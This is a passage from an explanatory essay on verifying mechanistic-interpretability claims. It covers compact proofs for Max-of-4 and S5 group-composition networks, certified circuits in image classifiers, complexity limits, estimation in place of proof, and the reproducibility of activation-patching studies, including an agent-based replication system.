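| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The team tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. Going from brute force to the cubic proof makes the calculation about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Going from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic one makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some variants guarantee almost nothing. For example, when the team used a cruder approximation for the contribution that bypasses the head, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%, although that contribution has little effect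 on what the networks do.

The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Among networks checked with the same strategy, those closer to this pattern tended to get better guarantees, though even for the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Across strategies the relationship is reversed, because the proofs that use more of the explanation also simplify the network more. A guarantee of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much calculation went into it.

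The method is most useful on longer inputs. Gross and colleagues reused the cubic proof on networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and guaranteed average accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is too many to run. Sampling suggests that the true accuracy on 20 numbers is about 99.5%, but a sample can't rule out that the network fails on some rare kind of input more often than it appears to. The proof guarantees that the network fails on at most 11.6% of all inputs, including the rare ones.

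### Two explanations of the same networks

Nobody had proposed a rival explanation of the Max-of-4 networks, but another family of small networks had two competing explanations, both from peer-reviewed papers. Compact proofs helped to show what was right in each.

These networks learn to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, subject to a few conditions. The main example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements, x and y, and has to identify their product, xy. For S5, there are 120² = 14,400 possible input pairs.

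In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) describes the proposed algorithm in three steps:

1. The network converts x and y into ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(xy).
3. It scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

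If z is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In one of the representations of S5 that the networks often learn, the matrices are 4×4, and the trace is the number of the five objects that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. That gives 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other permutation.

In 2024 Stander and colleagues described the same kind of network as working by elimination. On their account, each neuron is associated with a set of rearrangements, such as those that move the first object to third place. The neuron's two inputs cancel if xy is in the set. Otherwise the neuron fires and favours the candidates outside the set. There are 25 sets of this kind, one for each object and place, and 20 of them don't contain xy. Every wrong candidate is in at least two of those 20, so only the right answer is never eliminated.

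Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the networks, and the results were consistent with it. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks can't work by this kind of elimination because 53 is prime, so the group contains no smaller groups from which to build the sets.

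The results were similar. Swapping the weights for the two inputs cut accuracy to 1% in the original networks and to 4% in the new ones. Flipping the sign of one input's weights cut it to zero in both, and flipping the signs for both inputs did not lower it in either. Different results could have counted against the elimination account, but these are weak evidence for it, because networks that work in another way produce them too.

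### The structure both had missed

According to Wu and colleagues, both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues found both patterns in the weights of every network they examined. But neither team had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not show how the neurons multiply matrices, which is hard to see because each neuron only adds its two inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative (the ReLU function). Stander and colleagues specified when a neuron's inputs cancel but not how strongly it responds otherwise, and they left out the network's bias term.

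The missing piece is a small set of vectors. For the four-dimensional representation above, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors, and multiplying by any of the 120 matrices only changes their order. The simplest version of the circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors b and b′:

- Its input is b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′, where a is a fixed vector that all 25 neurons share.
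- Its output changes the score of each candidate z in proportion to −b · ρ(z)b′.

Since the matrices only reorder the vectors, one can relabel the pairs, and the total score becomes

score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)], summed over all pairs b, b′.

The elements x, y and z now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. The circuit therefore handles all 14,400 questions the same way. For the right answer, the first bracket is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but then the second factor is zero, so nothing is subtracted. For a wrong answer, some of those large values occur for pairs whose second factor is positive, which lowers the score.

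Both earlier patterns follow from this. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Each vector is unchanged by 24 of the 120 matrices, which produces the sets that Stander and colleagues had found. The new account also explains a puzzle from the 2023 paper, which is why the networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

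Theoretical work on training independently supports part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that under idealised training each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different), and that its weights take a simple form, which Wu and colleagues had already measured. The theorem covers every finite group, but it assumes neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. Their account of how the neurons jointly produce the answer covers only groups in which the order of x and y makes no difference, which excludes S5.

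### How the verifier works

Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into a program called a verifier. It takes the network's weights, the group and a file of labels that assigns each neuron its representation and vectors. The verifier must be sound, meaning that the accuracy it returns never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the file contains. Without this requirement, a verifier could return an accuracy written in the file without checking it.

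The verifier goes through these steps:

1. It checks the labels. The matrices must really reorder the vectors, and all neurons in a circuit must share the same a.
2. It builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
3. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. The margin is the same for every question, so one run is enough.
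4. For each question, it uses the differences in weights to limit how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
5. It counts the questions on which the margin is larger than this difference. Their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network. If the real network scores the right answer at most 2 points lower and every wrong answer at most 3 points higher, the right answer still leads by at least 5, and the question counts. If the limits were 4 and 8 points, the question would not count, even if the real network answers it correctly.

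False labels can only lower the result, because they either fail the first check or produce an idealised network too far from the real one.

On S5, the verifier took 0.75 seconds per network and brute force took 2.20 seconds, about three times as long. The gap should widen for larger groups, because the computation brute force needs grows with the cube of the group's size, while the verifier's grows with the square. The time saved here is too small to matter in practice, but it is evidence that the explanation captures something about the network that makes most of the brute-force calculation unnecessary.

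### The networks without a good guarantee

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their average accuracy, measured by brute force, was 100% after rounding. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. A second verifier, based on the elimination account, could not guarantee more than 0% for any network, including new ones that the team trained without the bias term this account leaves out. Its idealised networks did favour the right answer, but by less than the possible difference between the idealised and real networks. The team could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account alone either.

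In 45 of the other 55 networks, inspection showed that the new explanation doesn't hold. In some of the 45, the neurons of a circuit don't share the same a. These networks tend to have larger weights and a higher loss (the error that training tries to reduce), so training may have stopped at a poor solution. Others have no neurons for some of the pairs, perhaps because they approximate the full sum with fewer terms.

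That leaves ten networks that seem to fit the explanation but have a guarantee below 95%. The averages Wu and colleagues report imply a mean guarantee between 54% and 77% for these ten. Either the worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic for them or the explanation is still missing something, and the guarantee alone isn't enough to tell which.

I find the 45 misfits the most persuasive result in the paper because all of them answer nearly every question correctly and show both of the earlier patterns.

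A researcher who relied on accuracy and those patterns would have applied the same explanation to all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues discovered that the explanation was incomplete when they tried to prove guarantees and failed.

A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is in its favour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier for the elimination account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Informal explanations can't be turned into verifiers mechanically, and the same team wrote the verifiers for its own account and for a rival one. Someone else might be able to prove a higher guarantee from the elimination account.

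*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) states that Wu and colleagues unified the two earlier accounts, but Wu's group claims only a step in that direction and says it understands roughly half of the networks. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the dispute to argue that peer review isn't enough, since both papers had passed it. They propose a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications, criticisms and negative results after publication. Such a platform might have revealed the conflict sooner, but someone would still have had to find the missing structure.

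### What the proof establishes

The theorem for one of the 45 successful networks is that it answers at least 95% of the 14,400 questions correctly. The explanation helps to prove the theorem but isn't part of it. Brute force proves a stronger theorem without using the explanation.

We therefore have to infer that the explanation is right from the theorem and the length of its proof. The inference is good here because a badly wrong explanation would be very unlikely to give such a high guarantee with so little calculation. The verifier also compares the real network with the idealised one weight by weight, and a high guarantee means that the remaining differences are too small to change the answer on most questions. This check comes closer than any comparison of outputs could to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stronger sense of faithfulness, in which the explanation's steps match the network's.

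A proof built from an explanation doesn't show that the explanation is the only correct one. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues rewrite their formula as a flat boundary that separates the identity matrix from the matrices of all other elements. Someone could present this as a different account of what the network does, and it would fit the weights equally well because it is the same formula. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to assess how accurate and simple explanations are. This can help rank two explanations that lead to different proofs, but not two descriptions of the same calculation.

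The proof also doesn't establish that the verifier uses the explanation its authors had in mind. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has a similar problem, because its Lean code reached the same theorem as the paper but partly by a different argument. The verifier checks labels and weights, and a reader has to judge whether the paper's prose describes the same thing.

Both general arguments treat the networks' numbers as exact, but computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding error, but they leave this to future work. Their paper gives the general arguments in full but omits the records of the runs, so a sceptic has to trust the code or rerun it. They note that a standard proof system such as the one behind Isabelle should be able to express the whole proof.

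It took three teams to find the explanation for S5, and people had to design the verifier by hand. Software could then extract the labels for a new S5 network, and the check took less than a second. But a new task needs a new explanation and a new general argument.

### Proofs that nobody writes by hand

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to avoid writing a new argument for each task, which is to find one general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. If such a procedure existed, researchers could apply it to any model with a crosscoder.

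The proposed proof bounds, layer by layer, how far the crosscoder's description can differ from the real activations. Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between features. The proof is simplest if each neuron responds to one feature at a time, because the features' effects can then be calculated separately and added. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 80%, but also raised reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for some single layers but are still too loose to guarantee anything about the model as a whole.

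In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a different kind of statement, one about the sparse autoencoder itself. They start with a sentence and the versions of it made by replacing words with synonyms. At a given layer, they construct a region that contains the activations for these versions and calculate an upper bound on the autoencoder's reconstruction error anywhere in that region. The guarantee is about how closely the autoencoder reproduces the model's activations, so it doesn't require defining the right answer.

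For GPT-2, the certified error in any single coordinate was typically below 1 in an early layer and grew in later ones. Deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger errors in the later layers, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. Retraining one autoencoder with the certified error in its training objective cut the bound by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the region for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

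That may be partly due to the model, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. Each of these certificates covers only one layer and inputs close to one sentence. The proofs for Max-of-4 and S5 cover every possible input, but only for networks with a single layer.

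## Why proofs become costly or weak as networks grow

In a network with many layers, each layer works on the output of the one before, so errors in the explanation of one layer carry into the next. A proof must bound how much these errors can affect the final output. Calculating how the errors interact may use up most of the computation that the explanation saves, but assuming the worst interaction instead weakens the guarantee.

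### Errors that might add up

Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong answer by 1 point. At each layer, the explanation misjudges this lead by at most 0.01 points, and a layer can at most double any error that reaches it. The total error is then at most 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After L layers, the limit is

0.01 × (2ᴸ − 1),

which is 0.63 for six layers and 1.27 for seven. With seven layers, the proof can no longer exclude a wrong answer. But if the layers usually pass errors on at their original size, and errors from different layers are unrelated, they partly cancel. The total is then typically about 0.01 × √7, or 0.026. The network would nearly always be right, and the worst-case proof would guarantee nothing.

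Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer. In their Max-of-4 networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. They removed the simplest patterns from each matrix, leaving a residue that looks like random noise. The proof requires an upper bound on how much this residue can raise one number's attention score relative to another's. In the network they studied most closely, the true maximum is just under 1.85 points, while moving from one number to the next adds about 7 points. Finding that maximum requires multiplying the matrices out, which the shortest proofs have to avoid.

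| Method | Limit on the residue's effect | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and compare the entries | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices and find the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the four results | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
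| Take the root of the summed squares of each matrix's entries, then multiply the four results | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers in this task only go up to 63, so a possible error of 390 steps makes the explanation useless. A limit of 97 is less serious, but it still reduced the accuracy the team could guarantee for this network to 29%. They could guarantee 64% when they multiplied some of the matrices and got a limit between 5.7 and 7.9.

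The residue isn't entirely random either. When Gross and colleagues replaced its entries with random values of similar size, its maximum effect fell from 1.85 points to about 1.3. They suspect that training allows larger errors for large numbers because the largest number in an input tends to exceed the rest by more when it is large.

They also speculate that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. If so, more interpretability research would not fix the problem, because there would be no such reason to find. Their evidence comes from one-layer networks, so this remains a guess for language models. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

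### Estimates in place of guarantees

The 0.026 figure above is an estimate of this kind. It treats the errors as unrelated because nobody has given a reason to think otherwise. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed cumulant propagation, a general method based on this presumption. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running it on any particular input. Cumulants are statistics such as the average, the variance and measures of how several quantities vary together.

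The centre, an AI alignment non-profit, has since set itself the goal of beating random sampling, which estimates a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. A talk titled *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this goal, the matching sampling principle. It holds that an algorithm using the network's structure should be able to estimate any such quantity at least as well as sampling does.

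In May 2026 the centre reached the goal for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks without attention. Its method estimates a network's expected output with substantially less computation than sampling if the layers are wide and the weights are random, as they are before training. The method probably works best on random weights, though, because training creates the dependencies between weights that interpretability researchers want to explain.

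Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the centre would consider it a major research breakthrough just to match sampling. Pythia-160M has several hundred thousand times as many parameters as that 432-parameter model. *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained two-layer MLPs, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the centre's methods for random networks.

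Even a successful estimate would lack soundness, because it could be too high or too low. Researchers can check it against random sampling when the event is common. But if a failure happens on one input in a billion, a million random inputs will almost certainly contain no example, so sampling can't confirm the estimate for rare failures, where it would be most valuable.

### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

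Another option is to keep the worst case but prove less, by covering only inputs close to some chosen examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in image classifiers. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating all other components and comparing its output with the full network's on a sample of images. Hadad and colleagues require agreement on infinitely many inputs, in either of two senses:

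- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every image in a region around the examples, while the other components keep one fixed value, such as zero.
- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on each example stays within δ of the network's whatever values the other components take, as long as some image in the region produces those values.

Patching robustness deals with a common complaint about ablation, that setting a component to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

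Software for verifying neural networks already exists, but it normally answers questions about one network. Given a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden kind of output, the verifier either proves that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output or looks for one that does. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the circuit and the network into one larger network:

1. They make a copy of the circuit and place it beside the full network.
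2. For input robustness, both halves read the same image, and the copy's missing components have fixed values.
3. For patching robustness, the halves read different images. The copy reads an example, and its missing components take their values from the full network's run on some other image in the region.
4. The verifier has to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

A verifier can in principle settle such a question exactly for networks built from ReLU neurons. To save time, it often calculates outer limits on the possible outputs instead. As in the compact proofs, loose limits can lead it to reject a good circuit but not to accept a bad one.

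To find a circuit, the team starts with the whole network and goes through the components one by one, removing each one only if the verifier can still certify the rest. This takes one check per component. A more thorough version repeats the process until it can't remove anything else, which takes up to n(n + 1)/2 checks for n components. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, so searching over them would take 144 checks for a single pass and up to 10,440 for the thorough version.

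### What counts as a minimal circuit

People prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six nodes compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six nodes with XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂.

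| Level | Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks the circuit | All six nodes, since removing v₁ breaks it |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The quasi-minimal circuit includes v₆, which is always 0 and has no effect. The locally minimal circuit includes v₂ and v₃, which cancel each other, so removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both doesn't. A search that removes one node at a time can't be used to find that both are unnecessary.

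The circuit with v₂ and v₄ has no unnecessary parts, but it suggests that the network computes x₂ by combining x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. The circuit with only v₁ suggests that the network just copies x₂. Both circuits account for the output correctly, and a certificate of minimality doesn't establish which is the better explanation.

A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network lacks this property, because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together don't. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if the verifier checks input and patching robustness together, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images could also come from a single image. The last condition is demanding. It fails, for example, when two neurons always detect the same thing, because they could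 disagree in a mixture but never do on a real image.

The same property also lets the team calculate a minimum circuit size. Suppose that removing components 3 and 8 together breaks the network. Every working circuit must then contain at least one of them. Given many such groups, a solver finds the smallest set that includes a member of each, and no working circuit can be smaller than that set. In the experiments, some circuits from the single-pass search were this size, which proves that they were as small as possible.

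### The price of a certificate

Hadad and colleagues compared their method with the same search using sampled images instead of a verifier. They used four standard image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons for the digits and convolutional filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image, for the other three datasets. The averages below are per circuit, and the third column gives the share of sampling-based circuits that were input-robust.

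| Images | Sampling: time and size | Sampling: robust | Certified: time and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 seconds, 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes, 19.2 filters |
| MNIST | 0.31 seconds, 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes, 15.8 neurons |
| GTSRB | 0.11 seconds, 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes, 29.6 filters |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 seconds, 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes, 6.8 filters |

All the certified circuits were robust, and they were only 2% to 26% larger than those found by sampling. So a small circuit that agrees with the network throughout the region usually exists, but sampling tends to miss it. The results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by fixing the components outside the circuit at zero or at their averages were robust, and certified circuits of about the same size took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

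These figures amount to a false-acceptance rate, which is rarely available in interpretability. The sampling check accepted every circuit in the third column, but the broader claim that the circuit matches the network throughout the region is false for between about half and nine-tenths of them.

Each certificate also covers only one batch of images and inputs close to them, so a circuit that works for some pictures of stop signs may not work for others. The certificates show only that the outputs agree, which is faithfulness in the weaker sense. The networks are small ones from the verification literature, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect the tools to keep improving.

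### Why there is no fast method for every network

Faster verifiers will help, but complexity theory suggests that some of the difficulty is permanent. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the problem of finding or checking a circuit in an MLP are intractable. This means that if some widely held conjectures are true, no method can solve every case without the computing time growing impractically fast as the network grows.

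Even checking whether a proposed circuit matches a network on every input can be hard. For a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, one can build a network that outputs 1 if the variables satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. A circuit that leaves out the whole network and always outputs 0 agrees with it on every input only if nothing satisfies the formula. A fast way to check any circuit on all inputs would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A bad circuit may still be easy to reject, since a single counterexample is enough.

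Some questions still take little computation to answer. Checking a circuit on a fixed sample only requires running it and the network on each input. Adolfi and colleagues also found a fast way to reach a quasi-minimal circuit, which Hadad and colleagues adopt. The search lists the components in any order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back, halving the range each time. It ends when the circuit works but removing the next component would break it. For 144 components this takes about eight checks, but the result may contain many components that do nothing. Each check can also require a lot of computation if it has to cover a continuous region.

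Hardness results of this kind concern the worst networks anyone could construct. Training doesn't usually produce networks that encode difficult logic puzzles, and a trained network may have structure that makes the question easy. For example, the solver that calculates the minimum circuit size deals with an NP-complete problem, which has no known fast method for all cases, yet modern solvers often handle practical cases quickly.

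Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives another example, in which inputs are removed instead of internal components. Checking that a decision rule never needs a particular input is coNP-complete in general, as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. But Simas did this for a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks with four possible values each, or about 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier is a decision tree, so it divides the inputs into boxes and makes one prediction for each box. Removing a block causes an error only if two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks, so comparing pairs of boxes is enough to check every possible input.

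On 510 test inputs, 11 of the classifier's 16 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Across all 4.3 billion possible inputs, it needs 15, and for each of the four additional blocks Simas found a pair of inputs that proves the block is necessary. Most of the 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like a digit, so whether 11 or 15 is the more useful answer depends on which inputs the classifier will receive.

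Researchers can read a decision tree's structure directly, but they have to discover a neural network's, and Simas notes that finding and validating it is additional work. The verifier for S5 could check 14,400 questions with a single margin because Wu and colleagues had found a symmetry that two earlier teams had missed. Worst-case hardness means that nobody can count on a general-purpose program to make up for a missing explanation, though it doesn't rule out similar discoveries in larger networks.

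### Whether to aim for bounded claims

One response to these obstacles is to prove universal claims about limited sets of inputs rather than proving that a whole model is safe. Engineers do something similar when they prove that one routine in an operating system never writes outside its own memory, though they can't prove that the whole system will never misbehave. For a network, the claim might be that a certain component never becomes active on a given set of inputs, or that an edit removes a fault on those inputs and changes nothing else. A formal check can establish such universal claims, and when it fails, it may produce an input that breaks the claim. The explanation of the network's behaviour doesn't have to be the only possible one, provided that it is good enough to control that behaviour on those inputs.

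The main objection is that the claims people care about most are hard to state formally. The theorems of Gross and colleagues can cover any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification", and finding the largest of four numbers has an obvious one. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful or honest answer. Even in mathematics, where the terms are precise, experts mistranslated 11 of 50 theorems into formal statements. A rigorous proof that a chatbot never uses banned words would not rule out the same dangerous advice in other words.

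The set of inputs a proof must cover can also be hard to specify. A verifier can work with the region of images within a certain distance of a photograph, but there is no such region for all the ways of asking for help with a crime. Typical-case estimates have the same difficulty, since they also need a precise definition of the event and a probability distribution over the inputs.

The objection is much weaker when the network itself is the standard. Hadad and colleagues don't have to define a stop sign, because they only prove that the circuit and the network agree. Similarly, a developer could compare a model before and after an edit without defining harm. Such comparisons are useful and seem a realistic goal for formal methods if verifiers can be made to scale. But the edited model would keep any of the original's faults that the edit didn't address.

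Other claims combine a formal part with an empirical one. Suppose an AI assistant can transfer money, and researchers have found a feature that they believe represents the user's approval. They might prove that on a certain set of inputs the assistant never makes a transfer unless this feature is active. The proof would hold whatever the feature means, so they would still need experiments to find out whether it represents approval or only the word "yes".

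## Checking a finding by rerunning its experiments

When researchers can't prove a claim about a network, they can check it by rerunning the experiments behind it. Reproducing a finding means rerunning the original code on the original data, while replicating it means testing the same claim with new code, new data or another network. Biologists can usually only replicate a finding because the original cells or animals are gone, but interpretability researchers can often do both.

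### Why a network is easy to test again

Every copy of a network is identical, and researchers can read or change any activation. If an experiment damages the network, they can reload the original file. Rounding can differ between processors, but the differences are usually far smaller than the effects researchers report.

Most experiments on small models also finish quickly. Patching k components on n examples takes on the order of n × k runs, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). For the 144 heads of Pythia-160M and 150 pairs of sentences, that is 21,600 runs, which should take minutes because a model this small can process many sentences at once. Larger models have more components, and researchers often test the connections between them too, so they save time with attribution patching, which estimates every effect from two forward runs and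 one backward run. The backward run calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation.

### One patching experiment from start to finish

Suppose we want to know whether a certain head helps a model complete the sentence about Mary and John. The scores below are invented.

1. Choose two prompts. The clean one is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the corrupted one Mary gives the drink, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John".
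2. Choose a metric. A common one is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before it converts the scores into probabilities.
3. Run the clean prompt and store the activations. The logit difference is 3.
4. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's activation with the stored one and let the later layers recalculate. The logit difference is now −0.5.
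6. Divide the improvement by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs: (−0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.3. The head restores 30% of the difference.
7. Repeat this for other heads and other pairs of prompts, and average each head's scores.

This version, called denoising, tests whether the head's clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean one is necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The two tests can give different results. If two heads both supply the name and either is enough, restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings back the answer, but corrupting one of them in the clean run doesn't change it.

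A stored activation may also be incompatible with the rest of the corrupted run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, new kinds of prompts, and control tests that patch unrelated activations.

### Choices that change the answer

Each of the first steps involves a choice. The script that *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses for this task makes corrupted prompts by swapping or replacing names. If Mary and John swap roles, both prompts still repeat a name, so a head that only detects repetition may behave the same in both and score near zero. If Anna gives the drink instead, the corrupted prompt no longer repeats a name, and the same head may score high.

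The metric matters too. Lan and colleagues warn that switching from logits to probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. If removing a head lowers the lead of "Mary" from 8 logits to 5, the probability of "Mary" falls from 99.97% to 99.3%. The same 3-logit drop, from 1 to −2, lowers the probability from 73% to 12%.

Researchers must also decide what to replace an activation with. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) lists three options: the activation from another input, an average over several examples, and a constant chosen by training. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such choices matter. In one of their tasks, a model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The table shows four circuits they found for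 this task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using one method of estimating effects. The numbers of shared connections are calculated from the overlaps they report.

| Replacement value | How scores are combined across examples | Connections in the circuit | Shared with the first circuit | Outputs that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Sum | 28 | 28 | 19% |
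| From the corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| From the corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 3 | 20% |
| Average for each position | Sum | 33 | 14 | 41% |

The first three circuits match the model's outputs about equally well, but the third shares only three connections with the first. Readers of a paper that reported only one of these circuits would not know this.

The sample of prompts is another source of variation. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the average effect. When the effect was estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each one. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear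 in at least one of them. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. This rule would be easy to follow and would expose many fragile circuits. But the index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail because its unimportant connections vary, even if its core stays the same.

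Makou and colleagues found a core of shared connections in the circuits for a simple copying task. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequency and three repeats for each condition. The circuits differed even between repeats, but in every model except the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team recommends repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

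Their study also found the largest effect of a single choice. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping only the connections that the search selected. Others keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection, including many that the search rejected. Keeping these extra connections raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Rerunning the original code keeps all these choices the same and produces the same circuit, so it can't reveal whether the result depends on them.

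### An AI system that reruns interpretability research

Rerunning a whole research project takes more than patching a few heads. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system for this named MechEvalAgent. It uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to examine a project's code and data as well as its written report. They tested it on 30 projects, ten of each kind:

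- An AI research agent tried to replicate known results, including the circuit for the Mary and John task and the explanation of networks that find the largest number in a list.
- The same agent investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.
- Human researchers had published the remaining ten projects with their code.

MechEvalAgent answers a list of yes-or-no questions. The coherence questions cover whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the researchers followed their plan, and whether they reported effect sizes and uncertainty. To check reproducibility, the system runs the code, then a fresh session repeats the work from the plan and code without seeing the report. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which must agree within 5%. To check generalisability, the system has up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or new data, and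 one successful example is enough to pass.

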